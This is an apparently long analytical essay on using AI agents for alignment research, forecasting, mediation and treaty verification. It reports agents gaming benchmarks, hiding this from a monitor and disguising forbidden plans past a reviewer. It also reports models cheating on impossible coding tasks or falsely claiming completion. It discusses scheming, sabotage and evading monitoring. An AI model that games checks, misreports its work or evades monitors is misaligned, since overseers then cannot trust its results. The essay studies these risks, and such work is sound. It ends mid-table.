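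The ten winning methods also lowered scores on some general abilities. All ten passed a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but the check used only 200 or 300 questions for each ability and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Scores for general knowledge stayed level or rose in eight cases. A company would need a larger test to measure these losses, and then have to decide whether the safer model was worth them.

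### Comparing the agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, which exaggerates how good the winning method was. If every method were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 150 scores would still be about 8 points above the average.

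Even so, the agents were cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the chips used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's work cost $1,200.

Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no clear difference to their results. People had contributed mainly earlier, by deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. This division of labor suits AI well because people do a limited amount of careful work, and agents can then try hundreds of methods on the resulting benchmarks.

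A further experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. The result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's own training, because Sonnet was working directly to raise this audit score, while Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes.

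### Cheating and what the benchmarks miss

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, because the agents had cheated. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise the score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted.

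The 2.4 percent covers only cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the model the agents ran on, made the final decision on each suspicious case, and it may have missed tricks that it would also fail to notice in its own work. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder to raise its score might tamper with the scoring program or report only its luckiest runs.

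The study is good evidence that AI labor can reduce a failure once people have noticed it, defined it and found several ways to measure it. It provides little evidence about failures that have no benchmark, perhaps because they appear only in more capable models. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring the old behavior back.

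Work on harder failures may also be slower. Each agent tried about 30 methods in two days because training took only half an hour. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, testing 30 methods one after another would take three months. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. More compute would let agents run the tests in parallel, but they would then have fewer earlier results to guide each test.

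### Safety projects that need judgment

Small experimental projects without a ready-made score are closer to normal science. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to automate several of them in early 2026. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. Greenblatt largely solved this with better instructions and a program to coordinate the agents. The biggest obstacle then became the agents' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't.

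The agents still completed large pieces of fairly straightforward projects, each of which would take a person without AI help between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often made up for their poor judgment by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of work of little value. Suppose a good researcher would run the three experiments that matter, while agents run 30 to be reasonably sure of including those three. The project then takes ten times as much labor, and someone still has to recognize which results are important. Extra labor can make up for poor choices of experiment, but it doesn't help much with poor interpretation.

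Greenblatt expected agents to succeed soon at many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research, but he thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He thinks judgment comes mainly from pretraining or from practice in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. If he is right, the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining could improve judgment sooner than the earlier trend suggested. The problem persists in models newer than the ones he used. In Epoch AI's later trials, GPT-6 Astra mistook failures caused by its own settings for a finding about the models it was studying.

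### How honest research could mislead

Mistakes like these could do far more harm in research used to decide whether a new model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even without trying to deceive anyone. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

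Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI models aligns the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing hidden aims). If the estimate is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous model and then use it to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents aren't scheming, so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

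#### Fuzzy tasks

The argument begins with the claim that nobody can assess whether a powerful model is safe without doing fuzzy tasks. A company can't safely release the model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new model. Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgments. A red-teaming agent, for example, has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to present its findings.

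Human science involves fuzzy tasks too, and it has often recovered from bad judgment. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that scientists had time to correct that mistake, whereas one false conclusion about a powerful AI system could be catastrophic. This reply is strong for the most capable systems but weaker for current models, whose failures often do limited damage and give researchers something to learn from.

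#### Optimization toward what reviewers approve

Companies train models partly on human approval. When reviewers can't reliably tell good research from bad, this training also rewards work that merely looks good. The remaining mistakes are then the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 20 percent of subtle ones. A human team makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, of which 8 and 16 survive review, for a total of 24. AI agents make half as many errors, 10 obvious and 40 subtle, of which 1 and 32 survive, for a total of 33. The agents' work has fewer errors than the human team's before review but more after it.

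Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests as evidence that models pursue apparent success. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases. But the companies caught this behavior, so it doesn't show that errors have become hard to detect. Companies could check for undetected errors by having experts review a random sample of accepted work much more carefully, as long as the experts can recognize subtle errors when given more time.

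#### Errors unlike human ones

Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Once people know about this mistake, they can write a program that looks for revealing names. Such mistakes are therefore most dangerous the first time they occur, or when only a model would notice the clue. Another AI model might be better than a person at spotting such clues, but it might also miss the same things as the agent it is checking.

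#### Correlated mistakes

Human research groups often correct each other because they make different mistakes. Copies of one model share the same training, so a thousand of them may all overlook the same problem. In Anthropic's study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy had the small model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 percent of the methods for power seeking relied on one family of training techniques.

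The slight narrowing in the range of ideas did no obvious harm in the study. Scores continued to rise, and on two failures the agents switched techniques when a different one did better. They could switch because they could see from the benchmarks which technique was better. On a fuzzy task, the agents might agree with each other just as strongly and never find out they were wrong. A company could use models from several developers to get a second opinion, although these models learn from much of the same data. Human researchers also share assumptions, and nobody has measured how much worse the problem is for AI.

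#### Correct results, wrong conclusion

The last premise would hold even if every study were correct within its stated limits. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be misleading for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming. Each study always gives a reassuring result if the model is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory behind all ten studies is wrong, in which case every study gives a reassuring result whether the model is safe or not. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, which is about a hundred times higher.

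Ten more studies based on the same theory would hardly change that figure, while testing the theory would help much more. If tests lowered the chance that the theory is wrong from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1 in 370. A company with plentiful AI labor could therefore produce many studies and gain almost no safety if they repeated the same argument without testing its weakest assumption.

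The calculation is easy because it includes only one shared assumption, which everyone knows about. In real research, many groups of studies may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

#### Trusting AI research less

A company that expects hidden errors in AI research can give that research less weight. It might treat a million AI-written papers as if they were a few thousand human ones, which would waste a lot of labor but avoid false confidence. Alignment research would then be poorly suited to automated labor, but the company would know that it lacked good evidence. This depends on discounting the research by the right amount, and a company eager to release a model has a reason to discount it too little.

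### Splitting fuzzy work into checkable parts

Carlsmith had set out several grounds for hope a year earlier. One is that people can judge both a system's work and how the system produces it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. Similarly, researchers could study how an AI system behaves on tasks they can check and use this to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. For example, if they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2, they can train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that the model will also do well on level 3, which they can't grade.

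Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such predictions will be reliable enough. In their example, researchers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals dishonesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing, and nobody can check its performance on the real task. Success at level 2 is stronger evidence about level 3 if the two levels are similar, but people will find it hard to judge the similarity if they can't grade level 3.

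Carlsmith's other main hope is to use experimental research, which is easier to check, to improve people's judgment of conceptual research. For instance, a company could train an AI system without recent results in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the system's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. AI agents could design and run many such experiments.

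He also expects companies to work on these problems for commercial reasons, since customers want AI that can develop drugs or plan a business strategy, tasks whose results may take years to judge. But a solution might come too late. It might also be good enough for business but not for safety, since a company that misjudges a product plan can usually try again.

Many proposals rely on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single point on which the dispute depends, and a person judges only that point. Bowkis and colleagues see two unsolved problems with breaking a question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one. People also have to combine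 the answers, and existing methods don't properly account for answers that may be wrong for the same reason. The approach is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the AI Security Institute's alignment team divides broad safety claims into smaller problems, which researchers can work on in parallel and whose solutions they can check with proofs and experiments. This could make alignment research easier to check and to do in parallel. The later paper that Pfau co-wrote with Bowkis explains why good answers to the smaller problems may not add up to a sound assessment.

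Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its accuracy would provide a score. They also suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and measuring how many reviewers find with AI help. This would give a first estimate of how often bad research passes review, the figure missing from the acceptance formula for fuzzy tasks. The estimate would be too low if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

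Geoffrey Irving, another co-author, has since co-founded Resolution, an organization that plans to use a lot of automation and rely more on mathematical theory. Its founders argue that theory helps people decide which automated research is promising, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and compute needs.

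If researchers can turn a theory of alignment into precise mathematical statements, agents could divide the proofs among themselves as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But someone first has to find the right statements, and that conceptual work may be slow and hard to divide. As with verified software, a proof would cover only the property people chose, under the assumptions they made. A theorem about an idealized learning system might not apply to the model a company has trained.

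Time and expertise could also run short. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work for AI to learn from and few experts to grade its attempts. Using experimental research to get better at judging conceptual research also takes time, even with fast agents. He therefore thinks that holding back AI capabilities would remain extremely important even if companies automated alignment research.

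## Coordination and collective decisions

Holding back AI capabilities would take an agreement among competing companies, and probably among governments. Each might be willing to slow down if the others did, but not to go first or to rely on a rival's promise. AI agents could help them foresee problems, find terms they would all accept, and check that everyone keeps to the deal. But the parties have to trust this help, and only they can make the agreement.

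Forethought lists tools for most of these jobs, including forecasting, automated negotiation and treaty verification. Its later list, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, suggests organizations and products that people could start building now. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Task | Checkability | Parallelism | What more AI labor adds | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast events | High once the event happens, which may take years | High: each question is separate | Little beyond the best few forecasters | High: other decisions rely on forecasts |
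| Search for agreements | Medium: parties may hide what they want | High: agents can examine each deal separately | A lot, until negotiators have too many proposals to consider | High: some bargains are only possible early |
| Mediate disputes | Medium: agreement is easy to count but can mislead | High across groups, low within one | A fair amount, if people trust the mediator | Medium |
| Verify treaties | High for a technical test, low for rivals' trust in it | Medium | A fair amount for design, little for access | Highest: the lead time is long |
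| Design policies | Low: nobody sees how the alternatives would have worked | Medium | Little without better judgment | High |
| Win trust and consent | Low: a promise may not last | Low: each step waits for the last | Very little | Highest: the lead time is long |

### Forecasting

Forecasts can be scored against what happens, so nobody has to judge the reasoning behind them. AI has improved quickly at forecasting. The platform Metaculus regularly compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still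 scored higher than every bot.

Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people who have outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

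Adding more bots doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did. Extra forecasters help only if someone can tell which ones are good, and that requires a record of how they did on resolved questions.

Many of the forecasts that matter most for safety are very slow to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 5 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the 1 percent forecast by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. Forecasts about policies have the further problem that a government asking how dangerous the next decade would be with and without a treaty will see only one of the two outcomes.

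### Searching for agreements

A negotiation over ten issues with five options each has almost 10 million possible deals. People can examine only a few of them, while AI agents could estimate what every party would think of each one. Forethought considers automated negotiation most promising when there are too many possible compromises to search by hand.

But the estimates would have to be very accurate. Suppose one deal in 10,000 would satisfy everyone, and the agents recognize 90 percent of those deals but wrongly approve 1 percent of the rest. They would give the negotiators nearly 100,000 deals to consider, and fewer than one in a hundred would satisfy everyone. Better information about what the parties want would help more than a wider search, but negotiators often have good reasons to hide it.

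A confidential AI intermediary might help companies coordinate. Suppose two AI companies would each accept a six-month pause if the other did, but neither wants to say so first. Each could tell the intermediary privately, and it would announce a possible deal only if both had said yes. Both companies would have to believe that it kept secrets and did not favor the other side.

Once the agents have found a promising deal, people have to do most of the remaining work, one step after another. Negotiators have to persuade their governments, and a government may need its legislature's approval. Either the government or the legislature can send the deal back. AI agents can draft the text and answer questions about it within minutes, but they can't ratify it.

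Trust also takes time to build. Forethought proposes an organization that would make deals with AI systems that might have hidden aims, rewarding those that admitted them and helped with alignment. The organization would never lie to AI systems, and it would publicly keep small promises so that they had reason to believe larger ones. It would need to start well before crunch time to build up this record.

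### Mediation and persuasion

A 2024 experiment at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system, which they called the Habermas machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It worked in four steps:

1. The members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question.
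2. The AI drafted statements of the group's shared view and predicted how each member would rank them, to find the one with the broadest support.
3. The members wrote criticisms of the leading statement.
4. The AI revised the statement, and the members judged the result.

In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's about 56 percent of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI could beat a professional mediator. A trial with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

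Mediation can be harder to check than it looks. Counting how many people agree is quick, but agreement is a poor proxy for a good decision if the mediator persuades people instead of informing them. The Habermas machine did not check facts, so a group could also have agreed on something false.

AI has since become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI mediator with this skill might simply talk people out of their objections. Training it to maximize agreement would reward manipulation as well as fair summaries.

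A better test would measure whether people still supported the agreement a month later, after hearing the best case against it. This would take weeks instead of minutes, so it would be much less useful for training. Developers can also limit what a mediator does. The Habermas machine wrote statements for the whole group and did not argue with members one by one, which gave it fewer chances to persuade them.

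### Verifying treaties

Countries that all want an agreement may still refuse to sign it if they couldn't tell whether the others were cheating. Forethought suggests that AI could improve monitoring systems or serve as an arms inspector that doesn't leak secrets. An AI system could, for instance, read a company's confidential training records and report only whether the company had stayed within a limit.

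Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on equipment that would examine material from nuclear weapons and report only whether it met agreed criteria. The owner needed to be sure the equipment would not reveal a weapon's design, and the inspectors needed to be sure it would not approve a fake.

AI agents could search such equipment for faults and prove that its software had certain properties, and both sides could check the results. But those results would not show that the machine in the room matched the design. One solution is to build 20 copies and let the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other 19 apart. If the owner had tampered with one copy, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding it, provided they could recognize the change. People would have to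 build, guard and dismantle the machines, so extra AI labor would save little time.

Inspectors can't take an AI model apart in the same way. In the AuditBench experiments, even with the best tools, an AI investigator identified a model's hidden behavior only a little over half the time. A country would therefore have good reason to refuse an AI inspector that its rival had trained.

### Designing policies

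Forethought expects AI to keep lagging in strategy and philosophy compared with skills that are easier to train. Correct answers are hard to produce, and the people who usually rate AI's answers may not recognize good strategic thinking because few people are good at it. One existing collection of arguments has ratings from thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks useful training would need dozens of times as many. It wants people to start collecting them now, because having AI that is good at strategy even three to six months sooner could matter a great deal.

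This fits Cotra's worry that AI abilities may arrive in an unlucky order. She told 80,000 Hours that AI for policy design "just may not be that good". The forecasting results are encouraging, because AI nearly closed a large gap in about a year on work that has little to do with programming. But forecasting has a clear score and policy design gives AI no such feedback, so progress in forecasting is much weaker evidence about policy design.

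Cotra's warning about sabotage applies here too. A misaligned system might sabotage work that helps people think more clearly, because they might then realize that it was misaligned. Bad policy advice would be a convenient way to do this because it can look like an honest mistake.

### The dispute over perplexity

A current dispute among AI companies involves almost all of these tasks. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure called perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To calculate a model's perplexity, researchers give it a text and record the probability p that it assigns to each correct next token. They then calculate

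loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed an agreement among companies to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

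Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also identified three drawbacks of limiting loss, summarized in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Second, companies could make their loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

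AI labor could help determine how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this for open-weight reasoning models. Models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best of these models (likely range 35 to 75 percent). If the result applied to the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would bring at least as much progress as about one year without it. Ivanov isn't sure the result would apply, particularly if a limit led companies to put more effort into the other stages of training. AI agents could repeat the analysis on the companies' own models if the companies gave them access.

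Comparing companies is another technical problem. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 per token and averages four characters per token, while another has a loss of 1.2 and averages five. The first model looks better, but its loss per character is higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.24. Measuring loss per character on the same text would correct for this. Every company would still have to keep the test text out of its training data, and the others would need a way to verify that.

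Agents could also test how easy the measure is to game by trying to raise a model's loss without weakening the model. As with software flaws, anyone could confirm a success, but repeated failures wouldn't prove that the measure couldn't be gamed. The claim that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pretraining would take longer to test, because researchers would have to agree on which experiments compared the two fairly.

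Kaplan would also track finished models' general abilities, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Agents could collect much of this evidence, but they couldn't decide how much risk is acceptable or what power an inspector should have. Better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either, since a limit on loss most restricts the company that is best at pretraining, while a limit on finished models' abilities is harder on one that relies on reinforcement learning.

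A company can also slow down on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it cites that cost as its argument for shared rules.

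### When the wrong people coordinate

Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small groups gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and each has reason to fear that another will back out or inform on the rest. A tool that let the plotters prove to each other that they were committed would remove much of that fear. The same tool might also let rival countries prove they were keeping a treaty.

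Forethought is also concerned about tools for making binding commitments. Someone who could bind themselves to carry out a threat could use it for extortion, and others might then race to make threats of their own. People could also bind themselves to a permanent settlement before they were wise enough to choose a good one.

More AI labor on coordination can therefore make the world less safe even if the tools work perfectly. The effect depends largely on who can use them. Forethought proposes publicly available forecasts and audits that let citizens hold institutions to account without exposing legitimate secrets. It also wants projects that analyze public information to focus on subjects such as treaty compliance and to avoid revealing military weaknesses, since doing so could make war more likely.

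## Turning the criteria into a ranking

If two tasks each rate higher on a different criterion, the ratings alone don't determine which should get AI labor first. One way to decide is to turn the ratings into numbers and combine them, but the resulting order depends heavily on which criteria people include and how they combine them.

Published lists of criteria overlap only partly. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* lists five questions about a line of alignment research. Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten areas of AI research on seven factors. Forethought gives three features that make a task good to automate, and these apply to any kind of safety work.

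| Criterion | *Desiderata* | Wehner | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Does apparent progress reflect real progress? | Feedback quality | Clear inputs and outputs |
| Parallelism | Can many threads proceed separately? | None | Self-contained |
| Size of the tasks | Can people split off short problems? | Task length | Within reach of AI |
| Returns to scale | How directly does the work help align superintelligence? | Whether labor or compute limits progress | Worth scaling up |
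| Urgency | None | None | None |
| Company interest | Will AI companies see its value? | Economic incentive | None |
| Other | None | Insight needed, training data, risk of sabotage | None |

None of the lists includes urgency, so none can show when a task has to start.

Two projects with the same goal can differ in how directly they help. To stop a model from scheming, for example, researchers could try to make it behave well under every kind of attack, or they could find the parts of it that represent its aims and make only those robust. *Desiderata* predicts that the second project would succeed much sooner, even if AI labor sped up both equally.

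Company interest helps predict which research will get AI labor, because AI companies will probably control most of that labor. Even if infra-Bayesianism, a highly mathematical theory of learning, turned out to be the best route to alignment, the companies probably still wouldn't spend their whole budget for automated alignment research on it. But company interest shouldn't raise a task's rank for an outside funder, whose money adds least where a company would have paid anyway.

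### Wehner's scores for ten research areas

Wehner asks which research areas will first reach ten times today's pace because of AI. He compares five areas of safety research with five that make AI more capable. Each area gets a rating from 1 to 10 on every factor, and higher ratings always favor automation, so a 10 for scheming means sabotage is unlikely to be a problem.

To make the ratings, he skimmed papers and read AI-generated reports on the daily work in each area. He also looked at how many papers Google Scholar lists and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for how much insight they needed. Then he asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and combined them with his, weighting his rating 5/8 and the models' average 3/8. If he gave an area 8 and the models averaged 6, its rating would be 7.25.

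His calculation for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, goes as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.84 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 0.98 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.88 | 9.70 |
| Limited by labor more than compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 19.70 |
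| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 1.94 |
| Total | 8.6 | | 47.6 |

Dividing the total by the sum of the weights gives the score:

47.6 / 8.6 = 5.53

The next table shows his scores for all ten areas, then the scores with one of the two most heavily weighted factors left out. AI control means methods for using AI systems safely even if they have hidden aims, and agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model work as an agent.

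| Area | Wehner's score | Without compute versus labor | Without feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | 5.23 | 6.87 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 4.82 | 6.35 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 | 6.21 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.94 | 5.12 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 | 5.13 |
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **4.03** | **5.94** |
| Agent scaffolding | 7.35 | 7.65 | 7.29 |
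| Training efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 | 6.25 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.18 | 6.31 |
| Post-training methods | 6.21 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Pretraining methods | 5.37 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.27** | **6.02** |

Wehner concludes that AI will speed up most capabilities research before most safety research. The average scores are consistent with this, but the safety areas of evaluations, AI control and interpretability all score higher than pretraining research, which is a capabilities area. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring safety areas (1.89) is also wider than the gap between the safety and capabilities averages (1.24).

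### How far the scores depend on the weights

Alignment theory gets the maximum 10 on compute versus labor because theorists need very little compute, and that factor supplies 72 percent of its points. But needing little compute is useful only if AI labor can do the theory well, and Wehner gives the area 1.5 for insight and 1.38 for feedback, his lowest ratings on both. Removing the compute factor lowers alignment theory's score to 1.60. It raises pretraining research from 5.37 to 6.70, because compute is that area's main constraint.

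Leaving out feedback quality nearly eliminates the difference between the average scores for safety (5.94) and capabilities (6.02). Wehner's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that capabilities researchers can more easily tell whether they are making progress. He told a commenter that this factor influenced him most.

The conclusion doesn't depend on scheming, although the commenter had first thought it did. Wehner gave scheming a low weight, halving it because he was unsure whether AI systems will scheme. Without that factor, the averages would be 5.40 for safety and 6.34 for capabilities. Weighting all seven factors equally would widen the gap to about 2.7 points, so Wehner's weights favor safety research.

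Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that the results are sensitive to the weights. His model also leaves out how much of the work can run in parallel, where human bottlenecks slow it down, what happens when AI automates only part of a job, and whether researchers would move to other areas. Including human bottlenecks would probably lower the score for evaluations, since people have to decide which dangers to test for and whether the tests are realistic.

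### Objections to the ratings

The same commenter argued that alignment research might benefit from AI labor earlier than Wehner expects because more of it can use short tasks. Future AI may do very well on tasks that take hours and still fail at tasks that take months. To improve a model that can already do a week's work, capabilities researchers have to test it on tasks at least that long, so they wait longer for each result. Safety researchers can never run their decisive test, which would be to give a model enough power to take over and see whether it does, so they already rely on substitutes, many of which are shorter.

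On reflection, the commenter thought this was really a point about feedback quality. It also doesn't apply to researchers who make a model cheaper to run, since they don't need to measure new abilities, or to those who work on pretraining, since they can use perplexity. The argument therefore applies to post-training, data generation and scaffolding. If the feedback ratings for these three tasks each fell by three points, evaluations, AI control and interpretability would all overtake post-training and data generation. The capabilities average would still be higher, at 5.92 compared with 5.21.

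Another commenter, Ben West, suggested adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. For example, a thousand clumsy attempts to hide a back door in a program can help researchers test a monitor, but that many mediocre ideas for improving pretraining would not be much use. Wehner agreed and thought the factor would favor data generation, AI control and evaluations. The factor is similar to returns to scale.

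In the LessWrong discussion of Wehner's essay, one reader pointed out that his model assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. All five capabilities areas are about improving today's kind of language model, so none would cover a discovery like the transformer, the network design these models are based on. Wehner accepted that his forecast would be much less relevant if the next big advance came from a different kind of AI.

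Recent evidence about pretraining is hard to interpret. Wehner rates it as the capabilities area that AI labor will speed up least, yet Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's models have improved much faster at predicting text since early 2026. If AI labor caused this, Wehner's score is too low. But gw notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. The jump is consistent with Wehner's rating if human research and extra compute explain most of it.

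### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest score

Wehner's weighted sum allows a high rating on one factor to make up for a low one on another. This is misleading when a low rating on one factor is enough to make a task unsuitable. Suppose a task scores 10 for parallelism, returns and urgency but 1 for checkability, because nobody can tell good output from bad. Its average is high, at 7.75, even though people couldn't safely use anything the agents produced.

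Multiplying the scores penalizes a low one much more. The product for this task is 1,000, a tenth of the maximum. A third method ranks each task by its lowest score, which is 1 for this task.

The United Nations Development Programme faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. One objection was that an extra year of life now raises the index more in a rich, educated country than in a poor one. The same property is an advantage when ranking tasks for AI labor, because a better way to check the work is worth more on a task that can use a thousand agents than on one that can use only ten.

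The table applies all three methods to illustrative scores out of 10 (10 is best) for the five fields. Cyber defense scores 3 for returns because many reported flaws are still unpatched, and biosecurity scores 2 because much of the work is physical.

| Field | Checkability | Parallelism | Returns | Urgency | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense | 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 29 (1st) | 1,944 (2nd) | 3 (tied 2nd) |
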